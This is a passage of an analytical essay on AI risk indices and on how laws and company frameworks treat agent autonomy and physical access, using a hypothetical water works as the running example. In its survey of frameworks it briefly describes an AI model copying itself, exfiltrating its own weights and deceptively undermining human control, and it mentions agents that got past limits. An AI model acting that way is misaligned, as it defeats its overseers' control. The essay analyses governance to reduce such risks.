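The geometric mean would also be more defensible if "reach" included indirect routes to equipment, such as hiring a contractor.

Engineers who have real rates can multiply them instead of scores. If the invented water works has one dangerous change a year, the earlier figures for late reviews (83%) and float-switch failures (one in 50) give 1 × 0.83 × 0.02, or about 0.017 floods a year, roughly one every 60 years. People can check that rate against experience, but they can't do so with a geometric mean of 0.43.

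### TrustX and the highest score

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) uses a rule that works almost exactly like the maximum. An assessor scores an agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions, and the scores place the agent in one of three tiers. Tier 1 calls for measures such as documentation and audit logs, Tier 2 adds controls such as a kill switch, and Tier 3 can require outside validation and board approval.

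The framework's physical agents, which include autonomous vehicles, surgical robots and industrial automation, show why the rule matters. Liu and colleagues gave them 3 for autonomy, action authority (what the agent may do), blast radius (how widely harm could spread) and reversibility, but their average is only 1.92. Tool-using agents average higher, at 2.08, although they score 3 only for the number of systems they can reach and the routes by which data can leave.

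The averages come out this way because four of the twelve dimensions concern information (memory, data sensitivity, data aggregation and the routes by which data can leave). Physical agents average 1.5 on those four. On the other eight they average 2.13, above the tool-using agents' 2.00. Liu and colleagues set no explicit weights, but including four dimensions about information gave information a third of the total weight. A geometric mean wouldn't help, because it gives low scores even more influence. Physical agents would fall to 1.72 and tool-using agents to 2.02.

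ARC avoids the problem by placing an agent in Tier 3 if it has at least one score of 3 or is at level 5 on the autonomy scale of Feng and colleagues. Physical agents meet both conditions.

The average score can't separate low-risk agents from medium-risk ones, although Liu and colleagues say they keep it for that purpose. Tier 1 requires every score to be 1 and the average to be below 1.5, but if every score is 1, the average is always 1. An average of 1.5 or more puts an agent in Tier 2, but no agent can reach that average without at least one score of 2, which already puts it in Tier 2. The tier therefore depends only on the highest score and the autonomy level, which has the advantage of avoiding averages of ordinal grades.

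The framework is based on the principle that no number of low-risk properties should offset a high-risk one. This makes sense when each dimension is a separate way of doing harm. An agent that leaks medical records is no less of a problem because it can't move a robot arm. The principle makes less sense for autonomy, which causes harm only when the agent can affect something. Feng and colleagues' discussion of agency includes an unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator. The framework would give that agent a 3 for autonomy and so place it in the same tier as surgical robots.

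A rule based on the highest score also tends to fill the top tier. Of the seven typical agents Liu and colleagues scored as illustrations, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. One of the four only advises people, but handles regulated data. If each of twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring 3, about 72% of agents would be in Tier 3. Real scores are probably correlated, which would lower that share, but adding dimensions can only raise it. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, but argue that flagging a serious risk early gives developers time to build guardrails.

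None of the twelve dimensions covers protection that works without the AI, or how soon a mistake causes damage. Removing the float switch from the water works, for example, would not change any score. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that different users may score the same agent differently, but they report no test of how often this happens.

### Weights and sensitivity tests

Statisticians who compare countries have dealt with these choices for longer. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives technical guidelines for indices that rank countries on matters such as innovation and sustainable development. Mazziotta (2024), of the Italian statistics institute, lists ten steps for building an index. The first is to develop a theoretical framework, and weighting and aggregation come sixth, after choosing and analyzing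 the data. Later steps include testing uncertainty and sensitivity and returning to the underlying data.

The Joint Research Centre (2005) stresses the need to study how indicators relate to one another before combining them. METR's time horizon and a general capability index, for example, overlap too much to count as separate indicators.

The Joint Research Centre discusses "preference independence" as a condition for adding scores together. It means that the trade-off between two indicators doesn't depend on the level of a third. AI risk seems to violate this condition, because an extra hour without supervision matters far more, relative to an extra tool for reading data, when the agent also controls a boiler.

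A sensitivity test changes the weights, the rule or the data and checks whether the conclusion survives. Systems A and B make a simple example. Let w be the weight of physical reach, with the other two dimensions sharing the rest equally. B's arithmetic mean is 0.6 whatever the weights, and A's is

0.9 × (1 − w) + 0.1 × w = 0.9 − 0.8w

Under a weighted arithmetic mean, A and B score the same when w, the weight of physical reach, is 0.375. With equal weights, w is 0.333 and A is ahead, so raising w by just over four percentage points would put B ahead. Under a weighted geometric mean, B stays ahead unless w falls below about 0.18. People who accept the geometric mean could therefore disagree quite a lot about weights and still agree that B is riskier, while even a small disagreement among people who prefer the arithmetic mean could change which one they rank as riskier.

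The scores need the same testing. If a second reviewer gave A's physical reach a 0 instead of 0.1, the arithmetic means would tie at 0.60 and A's geometric mean would drop from 0.43 to zero. In this example, the geometric mean is robust to the choice of weights but very sensitive to errors near the bottom of the scale, where reviewers have to decide whether a system has a little physical reach or none. Nobody outside IMD can run tests like these on the AI Safety Clock because its component scores, if they exist, are not public.

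### A single number or a profile

The case for a single number is strongest in public communication. IMD aims its clock at the general media to reach voters and politicians as well as specialists, and "18 minutes to midnight" fits in a headline. Mazziotta argues for composite indices because the human eye can't see more than three dimensions. This is a good reason to summarise ARC's twelve scores, but a weaker one for the clock, which has only three. A single number also provides a ranking, which an inspector needs when there is time to visit only ten of 100 plants. And if the makers of an index publish their rule for combining the scores, critics can dispute its trade-offs, whereas readers of a table of scores make their own trade-offs without stating them.

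Repeated warnings can lose their effect, however. Critics of the Doomsday Clock have made this complaint for years, according to The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse*, and compare it to the boy who cried wolf. A clock's hand can also move only so far before it reaches midnight. At its average pace between September 2024 and March 2026, IMD's clock would get there around the end of August 2028. IMD does not forecast this, but before then it would have to slow the hand, move it back or explain what midnight means. The keepers of the Doomsday Clock have resorted to moving it by seconds, and in 2026 they moved it forward by four, to 85 seconds to midnight.

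A profile, which gives each score separately, is better than a single index for deciding what to do. On a 60-minute dial, 18 minutes to midnight is 70% of the way to midnight. If that reading were an average of three scores, they could be 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, or 0.7 each. In the first case, physical reach is still low, and the urgent task might be to keep agents away from equipment. In the second, agents already control a good deal of equipment, and better safeguards at the plants might come first. Different people would also have to act, because developers determine what a model can do, customers set its permissions and plant engineers decide what it can reach.

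If the owner of the hypothetical waterworks connected the same agent to 99 more plants, only the number of sites and the total number of unapproved changes would rise in a profile, so a reader could immediately see where the new risk came from.

Profiles can mislead too. The Joint Research Centre warns that presenting the same index information in different ways can influence the policy message. The same is true of a profile, because a minister can quote only the figure that improved. Someone also has to decide how bad a mixed profile is, and a law with a fixed threshold can't leave that undecided.

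Publishing the component scores alongside the combined index would meet most of these objections. Users of ARC already see the twelve scores behind each tier, so they can tell whether an agent is in Tier 3 because of its data or because it drives a car. IMD could similarly put three small dials beside the clock and state how it combines them. It could show regulation on a fourth dial, so readers could tell whether the danger had fallen or a government had only promised to reduce it.

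## Autonomy and physical access as criteria in laws and company frameworks

A law or company safety framework that uses autonomy or physical access as a criterion needs to define the property, specify how to measure it, set the level that matters and state what happens at that level. Few of the frameworks in use do all four.

### The EU AI Act

The Act first uses autonomy to decide what it covers. Article 3(1), which the European Commission quotes in its answers to common questions, describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system's outputs must also be able to "influence physical or virtual environments". These phrases exclude little, so the definition covers both a chatbot that only answers typed questions and an agent that runs a pump unsupervised.

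Obligations under the EU AI Act depend mainly on what people use the system for. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or has one of the listed uses in eight sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure. Its provider then needs a risk management system, logs and human oversight. Autonomy plays only a small part in this classification. Article 6 exempts some systems in the listed areas if they only perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improve work that a person has already finished.

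The Act does not clearly classify the agent at the invented water works. The infrastructure entry covers "safety components" in the supply of water, and the Act's definition includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, which fits an agent that can flood a site. But a recital, one of the explanatory passages before the articles, describes the safety components of infrastructure as systems the infrastructure doesn't need in order to function. The owner could therefore argue that an agent that sets the pump all day is ordinary control equipment rather than a safety component. On that reading, the agent would not be high-risk even though it can overflow the tank, while an AI alarm that monitors the tank would be.

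*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for regulated products.

The Act also uses autonomy as a criterion in its rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic steps of arithmetic. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold based on the criteria in Annex XIII. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, these include the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to". The provider of a designated model must assess and reduce the model's systemic risks.

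The Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. The Annex refers to benchmarks and evaluations but names none, and it doesn't specify what level of autonomy or which tools would be enough. A provider therefore can't tell in advance whether a more autonomous version of its model would be designated.

The criterion about tools is also hard to apply to models, because a model has no fixed set of tools. If someone publishes a popular MCP server for industrial controllers a year after a model's release, the model can reach far more equipment even though its provider has changed nothing. The Commission would have to decide whether "has access to" means the tools that the provider supplies, those that customers usually add, or any that the model could use.

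Agents have no legal category of their own. The Commission argues that the existing definitions of systems and models cover them, but it calls its regulatory thinking on agents preliminary.

### The EU Code of Practice

Companies can show that they meet the Act's systemic-risk duties by following the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but it describes autonomy and physical access much more precisely than the Act does. One of its lists covers what a model can do, including "capabilities to operate autonomously" and "capabilities to control physical systems". Another covers the circumstances in which the model runs, including the "level of human oversight" and access to "physical systems including critical infrastructure". The Code therefore lists a model's ability to control a turbine separately from its access to one, just as it separates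 the capability to act autonomously from the autonomy a model is granted.

The Code also lists characteristics that make a risk worse. Three of them match parts of physical coupling: how fast the harm arrives, how hard it is to reverse and how widely the model reaches. The Code does not quantify any of them.

A company has to consider these entries as possible sources of risk, but none of them triggers a duty by itself. CSET explains that providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Equipment accidents are not among them, though the Code directs companies to consider major accidents and critical infrastructure when they look for further risks. The Code requires the company to set its own criteria for acceptable risk and to keep adding safeguards until the model meets them.

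Physical access can still change how much work a company has to do. The company's evaluations have to match the model's expected use, including the tools it will have. A company may do less for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, unless a known difference in the model's circumstances could foreseeably and materially increase risk. Connecting a familiar model to power stations would probably be such a difference, even if its benchmark scores stayed the same.

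The Code's firmest physical criteria are its deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, which start when the company learns that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying out its own weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
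| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days |

These thresholds are based on harm, so they apply only after something has gone wrong. They are also open to interpretation. A flood at the water works that took weeks to repair would be serious but not irreversible, so it would probably count as property damage, with a deadline of 15 days instead of two. The deadline might never start to run, because the company that made the model may not learn that the model chose the setting.

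### Guidance in China and Singapore

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, from September 2025, grades risk by the level of intelligence, the nature of the application and its scale, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). The framework has five grades, from "low risk" to "extremely serious risk", according to SESEC's summary for European readers, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Autonomy is not one of the three factors. It might count towards intelligence, but SESEC's summary gives no definition of intelligence and no rule for combining the factors into a grade.

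The framework's principles address autonomy more clearly. Under these principles, developers should build in human control "at critical stages" so that people keep the final decision, and add "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. How much control people keep depends on which stages count as critical. If the water works counted only its six reviewed changes, the agent could keep making the other 24 alone.

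The framework isn't binding, though Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first version of the framework, the same committee published a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. The grading system is moving more slowly. The committee released a draft national standard on grading AI applications in July 2026, and China Briefing notes an unusually long comment period of 14 months. Digital Policy Alert's *China* lists the consultation as open until 13 September 2027.

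Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to consider how autonomous an agent is, which systems it can reach, whether it can write to them or only read, and whether people can reverse its actions. It then recommends limiting the agent's tools and autonomy before deployment and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible step. These factors are close to what an engineer would want to assess for an agent at a water works, but the framework is voluntary and has no scores, so each organisation decides for itself how much access is too much.

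The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sets no such limits but gives the reason for them. It warns that when an autonomous agent fails, people have less chance to step in before the failure does harm. CISA and its partners also offer industrial plants voluntary guidance on physical access in their advice on operational technology.

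### Rules for machines that move

Governments regulated robots, cars and drones long before they considered AI agents, and under some of those rules a system's autonomy has definite legal consequences. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) examines how US, UK and EU policy covers AI systems that act in the physical world.

German law on self-driving cars uses the SAE levels. At level 3, the person in the car still counts as the driver. At level 4, the vehicle's "keeper", roughly its owner, is strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that this overlooks the manufacturer, the operator and whoever updated the software. EU drone rules distinguish drones that follow a planned route from those that can change course without a pilot intervening. Pilots of autonomous drones must pass theory and practical tests, while pilots of simpler drones need less training but must keep the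 drone in sight. National authorities often accept a pilot's own declaration that a flight poses little danger.

European data protection law uses a different autonomy criterion. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and gives that person a right to human intervention. Because the restriction applies only when no human is involved in the decision, companies have an incentive to add one nominally. Regulators' guidance therefore does not count token involvement. Perlo and colleagues ask how anyone could appeal to a human during a physical encounter with a robot.

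The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, due to apply from January 2027, comes closest to a legal limit on physical reach. It bars a machine from acting "beyond its defined task and movement space". The manufacturer has to define that space for each machine, and a machine that breaks the rule can't lawfully go on sale. An engineer can test whether a robot arm leaves a marked area, but a pump stays in place however much water it releases, so the limit on a pump depends mainly on how its task is defined.

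The Regulation covers machines with "varying levels of autonomy", a phrase also used in the AI Act, but it excludes self-driving cars and drones. One of the two laws requires records of safety decisions to be kept for a year and the other for at least six months. Perlo and colleagues call this a contradiction, though a manufacturer could satisfy both laws by keeping all its records for a year. The requirement that people can correct a machine "at all times" is a harder problem because, for a highly autonomous robot, it could mean either steering it in real time or sending it a software update the following week.

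Perlo and colleagues rated how far the rules for classic robots, self-driving cars and virtual agents cover twelve risks. Physical harm had at least partial coverage in all three groups, while five risks, including job losses and emotional attachment to machines, had almost no coverage in any group. The ratings are their own judgement, based on a review that they say is not exhaustive and that mostly leaves out military uses and China.

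Safety rules for robots that move freely between homes, shops and streets have three gaps. First, no process certifies these robots. Cars are easier to certify because they mostly stay on roads, and laboratories that test locks and materials are not equipped to test a robot's judgement. Second, few reliable benchmarks exist, and no law requires them. Third, it is unclear how the robots should be monitored after deployment and who should do it. The first two gaps are connected, because a regulator needs a reliable benchmark to certify a robot.

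### How companies narrowed the autonomy category

AI companies also set rules for themselves in safety frameworks, where they list dangerous capabilities and state what they will do if a model reaches them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each first treated autonomy as a separate danger, then shifted towards a narrower concern, mainly how much a model could speed up AI research.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework* (2023) tracked four categories, including "model autonomy", which it rated on four levels from low to critical. A model at the critical level could, for example, survive and copy itself in the outside world with minimal human help, or conduct AI research alone. OpenAI said it would release only models rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any that reached critical.

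The second version (2025) replaced this category with "AI self-improvement". A model reaches the high level if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the critical level is that, for several months, a generation's worth of progress in models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The high level requires safeguards before release, and the critical level requires them during development too.

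OpenAI moved general autonomy to a list of "research categories" and renamed it "long-range autonomy". It said a tracked category must meet five tests, including that the harm is severe and that the company can measure the capability. The research categories either needed more work before they could be measured rigorously or did not cause severe harm directly. The replacement is also hard to measure, since nobody can repeat the research of 2024 with a new assistant and compare the results.

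Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) also had four areas, including autonomy. Its only autonomy threshold was a model that could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. The second version (2025) dropped that area but kept thresholds for AI research, on the grounds that a model capable of such research could help whoever obtained it build still more powerful ones. One of these thresholds was a model that could fully automate the work of a Google team that improves AI algorithms. The second version also added a section on deceptive alignment, where a model works against its developers while appearing to cooperate. This section covers part of the earlier concern about autonomy, because it considers whether a model understands its situation and can act stealthily enough to undermine human control.

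Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) required stricter security for a model with early signs of being able to copy itself and survive unaided. The warning sign was a 50% success rate on a set of test tasks, the most exact of the three original criteria. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this into a checkpoint based on software tasks that take a person between two and eight hours. Reaching it led to more testing and faster preparation, but not automatically to stricter safeguards. The binding threshold became the ability to do AI research, starting with a model that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher. This arrangement lasted until early 2026. Anthropic's later automation index measures something similar, but the threshold wasn't defined in terms of it.

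Narrowing the category made some sense. Autonomy helps sell products as well as making them dangerous, and a threshold that every useful product crosses can't single out the dangerous ones. METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Although the two tests are not identical, that is well past Anthropic's checkpoint, so a rule that halted development there would by now have stopped all the leading companies. It is also reasonable to watch AI research closely, because a model that speeds it up could produce more capable successors before anyone has prepared for them.

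These thresholds for AI research can miss harm from autonomous agents doing other work. For example, an agent that can run a chemical plant unaided for a month but can't improve a training algorithm would count as less of a concern than an agent that writes excellent training code but has never operated physical equipment.

### Does any company set a threshold for physical control?

None of these versions has a threshold for controlling physical equipment. Google DeepMind has published safety benchmarks for robots, which Perlo and colleagues count among the few that exist, but neither version of its framework has a corresponding level for robots.

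The frameworks cover physical access indirectly, through hacking. OpenAI's 2025 framework places a model at the critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, so autonomy is also part of the definition. The frameworks therefore address an agent that hacks into a power station's controls, but not one that the power company has connected to them.

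This may be a fair division of labour. Plant owners and safety inspectors know which tank will overflow and how soon, which a model's developer seldom does. But the inspectors may not know what the model can do or how it behaves when its instructions conflict. The Code of Practice requires developers to consider physical access, but its four compulsory risks don't include accidents at a plant. The Machinery Regulation treats the machine as a product with a defined task. If an engineer connects a general-purpose model to an old valve, there could easily be nobody responsible for it.

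### Limits that do not wait for a threshold

In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the safety organisation Apollo Research instead proposes restricting a model's deployment context (where people use it), affordances (the tools and resources it can reach) and permissions (what it may do with them). The proposal's main advantage is that organisations can start now, without first agreeing on how capable a model must be before people could lose control of it, or on how to detect that a model is misaligned.

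At the water works, the context is a public water supply, which calls for caution with any model. The agent's affordances are the sensors, the pump and the valve, and the owner could refuse to add a tool that runs code. Its permissions let it make 24 changes a day without approval, and the owner could limit these to changes that can't raise the water level quickly. The owner can decide all this without a benchmark score, and a new model wouldn't change any of it.

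Apollo's three factors resemble the Code's list of circumstances, but the Code applies only to models with systemic risk. A limit on permissions could also apply to a weak model. This broader coverage matters for accidents because an unreliable agent can flood a tank even if it isn't especially capable.

The main objection to restricting agents before anyone has found a dangerous capability is that the restrictions will also apply to many harmless agents, and a company that accepts them may lose business to one that doesn't. Apollo presents these restrictions as a complement to work on capabilities, which is sensible, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got past similar limits.

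### Four questions for each framework

The table applies the same questions to all of these texts.

| Framework | Is the property defined? | Is a measure named? | Is there a threshold? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | Only in outline | No | Any autonomy will do | The system may fall under the Act |
| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | No | Evaluations in general | None for autonomy or tools | The Commission may designate the model |
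| EU Code of Practice | Lists capability and access separately | Evaluations chosen by the company | Set by the company | More safeguards until the risk is acceptable |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Task and movement space, for each machine | Conformity testing | The edge of that space | No lawful sale |
| China, Framework 2.0 | Autonomy is not a separate factor | None reported | Five grades of risk | Graded advice, not binding |
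| Singapore, agentic AI | In words, for both properties | No | No | Advice to limit access and add approvals |
| International AI Safety Report | In words | Reviews several | No | Nothing directly |
| OpenAI, 2023 | General autonomy | Capability tests | High and critical | No release, then no further development |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Speeding up AI research | Comparison with 2024 | High and critical | Safeguards before release, then during development |
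| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Running copies of itself | Capability tests | One level | A plan of safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Automating research, evading control | Capability tests | Separate levels for each | A plan of safeguards |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Early self-copying ability | A set of tasks | 50% success | Stricter security |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Doing a researcher's job | Representative tasks | An entry-level researcher | Stricter security |
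| Apollo Research | Context, affordances and permissions | No | None needed | Limits from the start |

Companies' criteria mostly cover how autonomously a system is able to act, which companies can test before release. Singapore's advice and Apollo's proposal cover the autonomy and access a system is granted. All of them barely cover the autonomy a system exercises in use.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

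A fixed threshold lets everyone know beforehand what will happen. A company can plan for it, outsiders can check whether the company kept its word, and managers under pressure to release a product can't easily decide at the last minute that the result doesn't count. These advantages shrink if the company can rewrite the threshold, which makes it a weaker constraint than a law. All three companies changed theirs, possibly for good reasons.

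Owners can also get below a threshold without reducing the risk. Suppose a law required a safety review for any plant whose agent made more than 20 unapproved changes a day. The water works, with 24, would need one. Its owner could send four of those changes to the operator, who approves them without reading, or divide the work between two agents that make 12 changes each. Either way, the plant would avoid the review, and the tank would be just as likely to overflow. An inspector free to use judgement would notice this. But two inspectors might disagree about an honest owner's plant, and the owner couldn't know beforehand which one would come.

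A threshold based on the equipment would be harder to avoid. The law could require a review wherever an agent can cause a flood, fire or injury faster than a person could realistically respond. Dividing the work between agents would not change how long a tank takes to fill. Engineers would still dispute what counts as a realistic response time, but they already estimate process safety time for other purposes.

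The EU's rules on systemic risk combine the two methods. Models that cross the computing threshold are presumed to fall under the rules, though providers can contest this, and the Commission can designate other models individually. The weakness so far is where the threshold is set. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that the chapter would cover about 5 to 15 companies, but they cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the threshold within a few years. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, let providers contest the presumption more quickly, and explore thresholds based on capabilities.

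The same structure could work for physical access. A regulator could presume that any agent able to change settings at a water works without approval needs a review, and let the owner rebut that presumption with evidence of a working float switch. The rule would be simple to apply but would leave room for judgement where the facts of the plant matter, and the owner, who knows those facts best, would have to supply them.
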